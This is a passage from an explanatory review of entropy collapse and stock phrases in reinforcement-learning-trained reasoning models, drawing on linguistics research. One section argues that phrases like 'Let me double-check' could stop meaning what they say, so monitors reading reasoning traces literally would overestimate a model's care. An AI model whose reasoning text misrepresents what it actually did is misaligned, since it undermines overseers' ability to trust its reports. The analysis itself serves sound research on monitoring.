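With a step size of 1, the logits move by +0.25 and −0.25. The ratio of the two probabilities goes from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.5, or about 2.47, so the probability of "Wait" rises to about 0.71. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.60 nats. For the same logit changes, the covariance formula gives a fall of 0.05 instead of 0.07, because it is an approximation for small steps.

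Training made "Wait" more likely because it appeared in correct traces, whether or not it helped. The "Hold on" trace might have failed because of an arithmetic error twenty lines later, but its failure still raised the probability of "Wait" more than the result of any other single trace.

Chance can also work against "Wait". If the "Hold on" trace had been correct, along with only one of the three "Wait" traces, the probability of "Wait" would have dropped to 0.48 and entropy would have risen to 0.69. Chance can make a phrase somewhat more likely, but a steady preference requires the phrase to correlate with correct answers or to start out more likely than a synonym, as "Wait" did in the three-phrase example.

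### Does the account fit real training?

Cui and colleagues tested their formula by plotting the covariance and the loss of entropy over a training run, and the two curves looked very similar. But later studies found weaker agreement. Jin and colleagues recorded both quantities at every step under five training settings and found generally small correlations. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared the formula's predictions with the actual changes in entropy in three Qwen models and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08.

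The two groups give different reasons. Hao and colleagues object that Cui and colleagues applied the formula as if every prompt in a batch had the same entropy. Jin and colleagues point to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the model's weights. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The original test was also easier to pass because it treated each trace as a single action and compared general trends. The covariance account is therefore a reasonable explanation of the long-run direction but a poor predictor of individual steps.

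Hao and colleagues derived another estimate from four factors, namely the token's probability, its advantage, the entropy at that position and whether GRPO's limit on large changes cuts off the update. Its rank correlations with the measured changes were 0.61 to 0.72. It keeps the basic idea of the first account and divides tokens into four cases:

| | In a correct trace | In a wrong trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
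| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their formula, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy at that position. In the hand-worked update the threshold was 0.51, so "Wait" was likely and "Hold on" was unlikely. Three of the four traces lowered entropy, and the one that raised it used "Wait" and reached a wrong answer.

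In practice, the narrowing comes mostly from training on correct traces. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, final entropy was 0.015 nats, compared with 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Most of the tokens a model samples are ones it was already likely to produce, so training on correct traces mainly strengthens its usual wording, while training on wrong traces mainly weakens it.

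Training probably also discourages unusual wording that happens to appear in wrong traces. Cui and colleagues scored each token by multiplying its log-probability minus the batch average by its advantage minus the batch average. The mean score was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 for the top 0.02%. A high score requires either a likely token in a correct trace or an unlikely token in a wrong one. A likely token could hardly reach 5.65, because its log-probability can exceed the average by no more than roughly the policy entropy, and its advantage cannot exceed 2.65 with eight traces per problem. Policy entropy would have to be above 2 nats, more than five times the starting value in Jin and colleagues' model. The highest scores therefore probably belong to very unlikely tokens in wrong traces.

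Repetition in training speeds up the collapse. Jin and colleagues found that final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch of traces, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With one update per batch, entropy also fell to 0.024 nats when they used only 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000, although accuracy was about the same as with the full set.

Both derivations treat the logits in each context as independent, but a real model computes all of them from the same weights. A change that favours a phrase in one problem can therefore affect other problems, which neither formula describes. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that such effects spread. After training on mathematics, the model also became more certain when predicting prompts from a general instruction-following test, though the effect was smaller than for mathematics prompts. This spread could explain why Zhang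 and colleagues found more repetition on new problems as well as on training problems.

### Forking tokens and sparse changes

Entropy varies within a trace. When a model is copying an equation, the next token is often nearly certain. At the start of a new sentence, the model might choose "So", "But" or "Wait", and each would take the reasoning in a different direction. Researchers call the tokens at these high-entropy points *forking tokens*.

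*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) summarises an experiment in which updating a model only on its high-entropy tokens improved performance more efficiently than training on every token, particularly in larger models. Hao and colleagues included the method in their comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a small gain, from 44.2% to 44.8%. The result at least suggests that a model can gain much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from a minority of tokens.

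Token probabilities can also change most at these positions. In the hand-worked example, logit changes of ±0.25 raised the probability of "Wait" from 0.60 to 0.71, but the same changes would raise a token at 0.990 to only 0.994. Hao and colleagues confirmed in training that the entropy of high-entropy tokens changes more.

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares next-token probabilities before and after RLVR and finds a meaningful difference at only a small fraction of positions. These few changes could still cause widespread repetition in finished traces, because each token affects everything after it. If a model comes to prefer "Let me" at the start of a sentence, "double-check" may follow at its old probability and still become much more common overall. Training could therefore produce a stock phrase by changing only its first word. This would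 also fit Zhou and Li's finding that most of the narrowing in Countdown solutions came before the first arithmetic operation.

High entropy doesn't make a choice important, however. Entropy can be just as high when a model chooses between "Wait" and "Hold on", which could lead to the same calculation, as when it chooses between "factor" and "substitute", which begin different methods.

### Rising token entropy, fewer answers

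Entropy collapse is common but not inevitable, even in models that become more uniform in other ways. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 attempts at each problem from models before and after RLVR. They measured token entropy as well as *answer entropy*, which is −Σ *f* ln *f*, where *f* is the share of attempts that end in a particular answer. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

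| Model after RLVR | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% |

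Answer entropy fell in every case, but token entropy rose in two. This can happen because many token choices don't affect the answer. Suppose a trace has ten tokens, where one is an even choice between two methods that give different answers and the other nine are certain. The average token entropy is 0.07 nats and the answer entropy is 0.69 nats. If, after training, the model always uses one method but makes five even choices between synonyms, average token entropy rises to 0.35 nats and answer entropy falls to 0.

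Wu and colleagues suggest that token entropy might have risen because longer traces contain more decision points. That could apply to DAPO-32B, whose traces grew from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000, but ProRL's traces shrank from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500. For a fixed prompt, the entropy of a whole trace is the expected sum of its token entropies, so multiplying average token entropy by length gives a rough estimate. By this estimate, ProRL's total fell from about 4,600 nats to 3,400. Its complete traces therefore probably became less varied, even though its average token entropy rose.

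The training is also partly meant to lower answer entropy. Each of these problems has one correct answer, so a model that finds it more often will give fewer different answers. Counting the problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts gives better evidence of a loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with DAPO and with SFT. On 675 olympiad problems, the DAPO version solved 25 that the original had not, but failed on 61 that the original had solved. The SFT version gained 49 and lost 25. SFT has an advantage here because it supplies worked solutions.

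They also tested how well ProRL and its base model could predict other models' reasoning. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, where a value of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, perplexity on traces by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.76 for the base model to 14.91 for ProRL. Differences in format explain some of the rise. Still, ProRL gave less probability to another model's writing even though it had become less certain about its own next tokens, so its higher token entropy did not mean it had a broader command of styles.

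### What entropy-preserving methods achieve

*Clip-higher*, part of DAPO, relaxes one of GRPO's limits on how much a token's probability can change. With the usual setting, GRPO stops pushing a token upwards once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the batch. A token at 0.50 can reach 0.60, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%. Hao and colleagues counted which tokens hit the limits early in training and found that most were unlikely ones. Raising the probability of unlikely tokens in correct traces would increase entropy, so letting them rise further counteracts the collapse. Loosening the limit on decreases has the opposite effect, because rare tokens in wrong traces can then fall further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how both kinds of clipping affect entropy.

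Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on tokens with high covariance scores. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a random selection of them, about 2 tokens in every 10,000. KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-scoring ones. Both kept entropy well above that of ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% accuracy with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%. Clip-higher reached 38.8% on the smaller model and 47.2% on the larger one, but its performance later declined.

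Jin and colleagues compared these and other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Before training, the model averaged 20.4% and solved 68.4% of problems at least once in 64 attempts.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
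| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Dropping random tokens from correct traces | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Bonus below starting entropy | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Adjusting the weight of correct traces | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Average accuracy barely depended on entropy, but the methods raised the chance of solving a problem at least once by about two to five percentage points over ordinary GRPO. Extra variety should help on this measure, though differences of a point or two are uncertain because the benchmarks are small.

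The row for random tokens is a direct test of the covariance account. Jin and colleagues dropped the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but picked them at random from those with positive advantages. Entropy stayed lower than with Clip-Cov, yet average accuracy was almost the same. Selecting tokens by covariance therefore seems to help control entropy, but this experiment is little evidence that it improves average accuracy. In Hao and colleagues' results, Clip-Cov did better than GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model (45.7% against 44.2%) but worse on a 14-billion-parameter one (41.2% against 42.9%).

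Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, reduces the weight of tokens that they estimate will raise or lower entropy by a large amount. It reached 48.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over two training runs. They also showed that giving extra credit to high-entropy tokens can backfire, because it makes the changes at those positions larger, and entropy then falls faster once it has begun to fall.

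Several other methods try to balance the forces that raise and lower entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it according to how much each group contributes. It reports the best results among the methods it compares, on two base models and six mathematics benchmarks. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses a feedback controller to balance correct traces, which tend to lower entropy, against wrong ones, which tend to raise it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts its strongest penalty on tokens with low entropy and high covariance, where a collapse is expected to do the most damage.

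*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs from November 2026, recommends Clip-Cov but also reports its failures. In one group of runs, response length collapsed after an early gain. In another, low entropy accompanied "productive sharpening" and needed no fix. One group of runs without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. *What Broke & Why* therefore advises developers to read entropy alongside validation results, which is consistent with the weak link between entropy and accuracy in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

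### What average entropy leaves out

Policy entropy gives some indication of how varied a model's wording is. Jin and colleagues varied the strength of an entropy bonus and measured how many of the one- to five-token strings in the model's traces were distinct. Across four training settings, the rank correlation between this diversity and entropy averaged 0.88, and a Llama model gave a similar result. But a method that protects entropy doesn't guarantee varied text, as Zhang and colleagues' DAPO run showed.

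Entropy also doesn't depend on which words a model is more likely to use. A model that assigns probability 0.95 to "Wait" and 0.05 to "Hold on" has an entropy of 0.20 nats at that position, and swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. A model could replace much of its vocabulary, or start using a familiar word in a new sense, with no change in average entropy.

Averaging entropy over all tokens can hide a change in style, too. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains 20 choices like the one between "Wait" and "Hold on", each with an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the model settles on "Wait" every time, a reader will notice the repetition, but the average entropy per token will fall by only 0.013 nats. A much larger fall might come entirely from mathematical notation. Policy entropy also may not reveal template collapse, as happened with the agents in *RAGEN-2*.

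A model can also be certain of its wording when its reasoning is wrong. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave higher average token probabilities to correct traces than to wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. A penalty on entropy made the problem worse.

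## What does research on formulaic language in people suggest?

Entropy measures how predictable a model's wording is, but not what purpose its most frequent phrases serve. Linguists have studied that question in people for decades, because ordinary speech and writing also rely heavily on stock phrases. They have several explanations of why people reuse wording and how frequent repetition changes what words mean. Only some of these explanations are likely to apply to a model that writes for an answer checker.

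### Ready-made phrases

The rules of grammar allow many more sentences than people would ever say. In *On Speech Formulas and Linguistic Competence*, Pawley (1985) rewrites a real story that begins "I had four uncles" so that it begins "The brothers of my parents were four". The new version is grammatical, but it sounds like a literal translation from another language. Pawley and Frances Syder argued in 1983 that native speakers sound natural and speak fluently because they have memorised a large stock of phrases and partly filled frames, such as "X thinks the world of Y". English speakers usually talk in bursts of about three to ten words. According to Pawley, they tend to pause or slow down if they put more than one or two new words into a phrase.

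The linguist John Sinclair described two ways of producing a sentence. Under the *open-choice principle*, a speaker chooses each word separately, limited only by grammar. Under the *idiom principle*, a speaker chooses a whole phrase at once, even if it looks divisible. Sinclair's example was "of course", which now behaves like a single word. Sinclair thought that people try the idiom principle first and break phrases down only when they have to, as Wray (2012) explains in *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language?*.

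Alison Wray and Michael Perkins introduced a widely used definition of the *formulaic sequence* in 2000. As Orlik (2017) quotes it, the sequence is, or appears to be, "stored and retrieved whole from memory at the time of use". Its words need not be next to each other. "Appears to be" is important because researchers can't observe storage directly. Wray later pointed out that people who process a phrase quickly may be retrieving it whole or just assembling its parts faster, and that these might be two descriptions of the same thing.

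Researchers can count phrases without settling whether speakers store them whole in memory. *Lexical bundles in university spoken and written registers* (Biber and Barbieri, 2007) defines a *lexical bundle* as a four-word string, such as "I don't know what", that occurs at least 40 times per million words and in several different texts. Requiring several texts rules out the habits of a single speaker or author. Biber and Barbieri call the frequency threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and other studies have used 10 or 20 per million. Rates from small samples can also be misleading. In their 50,400 words of office-hour conversations, a string that occurs only three times already has a rate of 60 per million, so they counted it only if the three uses came from three different texts. Well-known idioms are usually too rare to qualify. For example, "kick the bucket" occurs about five times per million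 words in fiction and hardly ever in conversation.

### How much ordinary language is ready-made?

Erman and Warren (2000), in *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, classed about 59% of the speech and 52% of the writing they studied as ready-made combinations of words, rather than combinations the speaker or writer had put together word by word.

Counting lexical bundles gives a much lower figure. University classroom teaching contains roughly 8,000 of them per million words, so at four words each they make up at most 3.2% of the text. Both figures can be right, because Erman and Warren included rare combinations that they judged conventional, while Biber and Barbieri's method includes only the most frequent strings. Saying that half of a reasoning trace is formulaic would therefore mean little without a definition of "formulaic", and the same description might fit an ordinary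 human conversation.

### What stock phrases do for people

Stock phrases save the speaker effort. Pawley argues that speakers who don't have to build each clause can focus on planning what comes next or choosing one important word. A ready-made phrase also lets them keep talking while they plan, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the conversation.

Listeners and readers save effort too. Wray describes a 2011 experiment by Antoine Tremblay and colleagues in which people read sentences piece by piece at their own pace. They read sentences containing lexical bundles, such as "in the middle of the", faster and remembered them more accurately than matched sentences with less common strings, such as "in the front of the". Frequency can't be the only cause of such an advantage, because idioms are rare, yet people in another experiment read "take the bull by the horns" faster when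 the context called for the idiom than when it called for real horns.

In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) measured how predictable repeated phrases are in 187 English conversations. They collected strings of at least three words that occurred three or more times in the same conversation, and used the language model GPT-2 to estimate each word's information content, which is −log₂ of its probability. Words in the repeated strings averaged about 2 bits less than words in other strings, so they were typically about four times as probable. Their information content fell further as speakers repeated the strings. Some of the 2-bit gap probably comes from how the strings were selected, since strings that recur within one conversation are likely to be common in general.

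Many phrases also help organise what people say. Biber and Barbieri found that lexical bundles often introduce new information, as "I want you to" does in "I want you to write a very brief summary". They sort bundles into those that express certainty or attitude ("I don't know if"), those that organise the discourse ("what I want to do is"), and those that refer to things, places or amounts ("at the end of"). Each setting has its own set of bundles. Whole fixed sentences, such as "go ahead and sign that for me", were frequent only at university service desks, where staff repeat a few actions all day.

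A phrase can also show that the speaker belongs to a group. Wray summarises the message as "I am like you because I talk like you", and argues that people use a community's current phrases partly to get its help.

### Auctioneers and sports commentators

If stock phrases save effort, people should use them most when under pressure. In *Livestock auctions, oral poetry, and ordinary language* (1984), Kuiper and Haggo compared livestock auctioneers with performers of oral poetry and found that both relied on formulas. The researchers suggested that the auctioneers used formulas because their job puts a heavy load on short-term memory.

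Kuiper's *On the Linguistic Properties of Formulaic Speech* (2000) develops this idea with examples from auctions, horse races, ice hockey and cricket. A speaker building a new sentence has to remember details like the subject's number and the verb's tense until the sentence is finished. An auctioneer would have to do this while watching for bids, and choosing from a short list of phrases is easier. One real-estate auctioneer called bids as "I have X dollars bid", "I have X dollars", "X dollars" or just "X". Auctioneers ask "Any more bids?" but not "Has anyone a further bid?", although both are correct English.

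The order of events helps determine which phrases a speaker can use. Kuiper divides an auction into a description of the lot, a search for an opening bid, the calling of bids, the sale and sometimes an epilogue. Each formula seems to belong to exactly one part, so a listener who knows the formulas can tell what stage the auction has reached. The structures are also fairly flat. A race-caller names the horses in running order and then starts again, which requires less memory than placing one episode inside another. The traces that Maniparambil and colleagues studied had a similar shape after reinforcement learning, with long alternations of computing and checking, but their experiment did not test whether memory contributed to this.

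These performers speak at about the average speed of conversation, but often without the usual pauses, false starts and fillers such as "you know". Kuiper takes this as a sign that they are recalling phrases rather than composing them. But the evidence is observational, and memory is not the only explanation. In another study, Kuiper describes New Zealand race-calling as an oral tradition that each caller learns from earlier ones, so a caller might use a formula because it reduces the load on memory, because earlier callers used it, or both.

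### How repeated phrases lose their literal meaning

Kuiper argues that formulas often don't mean what their words say. An auctioneer who calls "going once, going twice" will sell the lot only once, and in cricket commentary a ball "on the leg" may be nowhere near anyone's leg. Although "going once" has lost its literal meaning, it still reliably warns bidders that the sale is about to close.

Frequent use can cause this change. Wray describes how people who often say a string may start to pronounce it differently, which weakens its connection to its separate words. They then associate a meaning with the whole string and pay less attention to its parts. A few centuries ago, "be going to" mainly described physical movement and only implied an intention, but today "it is going to rain" involves no movement. *À la croisée des corpus et de la phraséologie* (2017) quotes Sinclair, who calls normal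 text "largely delexicalized", meaning that many of its words contribute little of their dictionary meaning.

Repetition can also make people doubt that a speaker means what they say. Wray cites Gruber's 2009 study of defendants' apologies in American courts, which concluded that formulaic expressions of regret could come across as insincere. A sincere defendant may still use a stock apology, so the wording is poor evidence of whether a defendant is sincere.

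### Stock phrases in models' writing

In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built collections of model-written text that researchers can compare directly with human writing. For English, they had models continue 500 texts from BE21, a collection of British English from 2021, given the first 500 words of each. The rest of each original text served as the human comparison. The models ranged from a successor to GPT-3 to GPT-4.5.

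The phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the model-written texts and never in BE21. The shorter "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words, compared with 7 in BE21. BE21 has only about a million words, so people might still write the longer phrase once or twice per million, but the difference would still be very large. The longer phrase's frequency in the model-written texts is far above Biber and Barbieri's threshold for a lexical bundle.

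Most uses came from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The phrase was rare or absent in base models, which have only learned to continue text. It also appeared in models from different companies. Milička and colleagues suggest that it spread because developers often train models on text written by other models. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without such text.

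Their Czech results show why a phrase should count as a formula only if it appears in several texts. One of the ten most frequent four-word strings was the word "proti" ("against") four times in a row, with 1,017 occurrences. All of them came from a single text in which a Gemini model kept repeating the word.

Models also reuse grammatical patterns. In an earlier study, *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), Shaib, Elazar and colleagues looked for *syntactic templates*, which are repeated sequences of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template but share only the word "a". The researchers found 76% of the templates from model-written text in pretraining data, compared with 35% of those from human-written text. OLMo-7B, an open model, had begun to favour its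 templates by the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training. Later fine-tuning, including training on human preferences, did not remove them.

A model's recurring phrasing therefore seems to have at least two origins. Many of its sentence patterns come from pretraining, but later training can make a particular phrase common. Neither study examined reasoning traces or isolated the effect of rewarding correct answers, so the studies are better evidence that models have stock phrases than that reinforcement learning produces them.

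### Two predictions for reasoning traces

Kuiper's work suggests that a stock phrase in a trace may mark a real step in the reasoning. Solving mathematics problems, like working at a service desk or an auction, involves a limited set of recurring actions, so phrases could become attached to particular actions. If so, "Let me double-check" should usually come just before a check and rarely elsewhere.

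Testing whether a phrase is linked to a check requires comparing how often a check follows the phrase with how often one follows other sentences at similar points in the work. Suppose the model recalculates something after 90% of its uses of "Let me double-check". This would be good evidence of a link if the rate after other sentences were only 20%, but not if it were also 90%. Even a strong link would not show that the phrase causes the check, which requires tests that change the phrase and observe what happens next.

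The second prediction is that the phrases may lose their literal meaning. "Wait" might become a way to begin a paragraph, whether or not the model has found a problem. "Let me double-check" might introduce a restatement of the answer with no new calculation. A monitor that interpreted these phrases literally would then overestimate how careful the model had been.

Both predictions can be true of the same phrase, as they are of "going once". If "Wait" always came before a change of method, a monitor that had learned this from the model's earlier traces could use the word to predict the change, even if it no longer expressed doubt. A monitor that relied only on the word's ordinary meaning could misread it. A phrase would be most misleading if it had lost both its literal meaning and any regular function but still sounded like careful reasoning.

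### Formulas without a listener

The comparison with people is weakest on effort. A speaker saves work by reusing a phrase, but a standard transformer does about as much computation to produce a predictable token as a surprising one. Auctioneers use formulas to spare their working memory, whereas a model's trace is its working memory, and stock phrases take up room in it. People also use formulas to fit into a community, but a model has none to join when it writes a trace that only an answer checker will score. Reinforcing likely tokens could produce similar-looking repetition without any of these motives.

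Listeners also help keep human formulas stable. Kuiper recounts an experiment by the linguist Charles Ferguson, who stopped replying to a secretary's "good morning" and only smiled. By the second day the secretary and several colleagues were giving him strange looks, and on the third he gave up, afraid of lasting damage. An auctioneer who said "going twice" at random would also confuse the bidders. When training rewards only the final answer, nobody reacts if a model writes "Let me double-check" and then does something other than check.

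Kuiper notes that performers also have to vary their formulas to keep audiences interested, which is one reason the real-estate auctioneer had several ways of calling the same bid. A model gets no such benefit from varying its wording, so its traces could become more repetitive than an auctioneer's speech.

A reasoning trace still has one reader, the model itself, which conditions each new token on what it has already written. The model has learned from human text that a check tends to follow "Let me double-check". If checking leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning should tend to preserve that connection. This protects a phrase's ordinary meaning only where that meaning helps the model reach the answer. It doesn't protect the meaning of a phrase that has no effect on the answer, or of one that would work equally well for the model with a new meaning.

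Phrases also change meaning in human language, but speakers and listeners usually adopt the new meaning together, and the change can be slow. "Be going to" took centuries to shift from describing movement to expressing the future. Reinforcement learning can change what a model means by a word in a few thousand updates, while its human readers keep using the old meaning, so the word could look normal to them.

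## Where do the favoured phrases come from, and do they do any work?

Reinforcement learning can only reward text that a model already writes sometimes, so most stock phrases must come from earlier training. Experiments that follow models through several stages of training support this. Reinforcement learning then makes some of these phrases more common and removes others. Whether the surviving phrases help a model reach its answer is a separate question.

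### One format out of several

Most open models have undisclosed pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining data combined general mathematical text with sets of solved problems in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, each in its own style, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers.

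A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets first answered in a mixture of formats. Within its first pass through the problems, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during that pass. By the end, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some English solutions and gave similar accuracy on a single attempt.

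Models usually converged on the format that was most accurate at the start. For example, one small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it converged on TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. There were exceptions. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy fell. A 1-billion-parameter model also converged on English, although English was its rarest format at first and TinyGSM was more accurate.

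Some of the uniformity is decorative. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs, then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Python treats the two kinds alike, so the choice could not affect the answer.

### Selection among reasoning patterns

In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) looked for the same kind of selection among ways of solving a problem. Their tasks were an easy version of Countdown, long arithmetic expressions and variations on difficult competition problems. They sorted traces into patterns, such as checking each inequality immediately or checking them all at the end. They estimated a pattern's success rate by giving the model the beginning of a trace that followed the pattern and letting the model finish.

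After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rate of each pattern sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly in Countdown. Accuracy can still rise in that case, because it depends on both quantities:

accuracy = Σ (share of traces using pattern *r*) × (success rate of pattern *r*)

Suppose one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. A model that uses each half the time gets 55% of its answers right. If it uses the better pattern 90% of the time, it gets 75% right without improving at either.

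Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that first picks a pattern and then produces an answer. In this model, training converges on the pattern with the highest success rate, though convergence can be slow if the starting model is weak. Real training can miss the best pattern, as it did when the small model in *Echo Chamber* settled on a less accurate format.

Phrases that usually accompany a successful pattern, such as an opening "First", can spread along with it.

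### What students inherit from their teachers

SFT passes on style more directly, because a student model imitates its teacher's wording. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, tested whether students also learn the structure of the reasoning. They collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for about 500,000 mathematics problems, then trained separate copies of four student models on each teacher's traces.

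R1 often moved to a new idea before taking the last one very far, while gpt-oss followed longer chains of deduction. The students inherited these patterns, and the students of gpt-oss had higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Student model | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
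| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

R1's traces were easier to imitate but less useful as training data. After training on them, Qwen3-8B gave a probability above 90% to about three quarters of the tokens. Such predictable text can make training look successful even if the student hasn't learned to make the harder choices.

To see how much individual steps mattered, the researchers deleted some at random and retrained the students. Performance dropped severely with the gpt-oss traces but changed little with R1's. Removing the R1 traces with the most frequent branching improved accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points on one benchmark. Many of R1's steps were therefore unnecessary for training the students, though they might still have helped R1 itself find the answers.

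### Where "Wait" comes from

The word "wait" has a similar history. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. They classed a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Three of the groups they compared were:

| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
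| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first group gained a median of 42.9 percentage points in accuracy, so large gains don't require the word "wait". One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a set of competition problems and wrote the word only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

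OLMo 3's developers released its intermediate versions, so its use of "wait" can be compared across training stages. The model used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining, and 4.03 times after a second stage whose data included reasoning traces. This suggests that the traces caused the increase, but the comparison can't show which examples were responsible.

The effect of reinforcement learning then depended on the recipe. The developers' own version raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO for 400 steps, the rate fell to about 0.8 times its starting value. The rise in "wait" that DeepSeek-AI saw in R1-Zero therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning introduced the word, since the base model may already have used it.

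Reinforcement learning can also remove an inherited phrase completely. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word never appeared in about 3.1 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many early traces had reached the length limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter traces. But "wait" also nearly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, so length alone doesn't explain its loss.

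### Reverting to English

The clearest inherited preference is for a whole language. *Cross-lingual collapse* occurs when a model receives problems in one language but increasingly reasons in the language that dominated its pretraining, usually English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained three small models with GRPO. They rewarded correct answers and measured what share of the words in each trace belonged to the language of the problem. Some of the results were:

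| Model and language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in the problem's language, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B, Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
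| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

Collapse was therefore common but depended on the combination of model and language. Llama improved almost as much in Thai, where it mostly kept the language, as in Ukrainian, where it switched.

Harder problems could also trigger the switch. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, the Qwen model still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. Adding harder problems to the training set cut this to 14.5%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on Korean GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on a harder test.

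English probably helped these models reach the answer. A larger OLMo model initially solved 46.4% of problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only in English. After training on Chinese problems, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English. It apparently learned to use its stronger English reasoning on Chinese problems.

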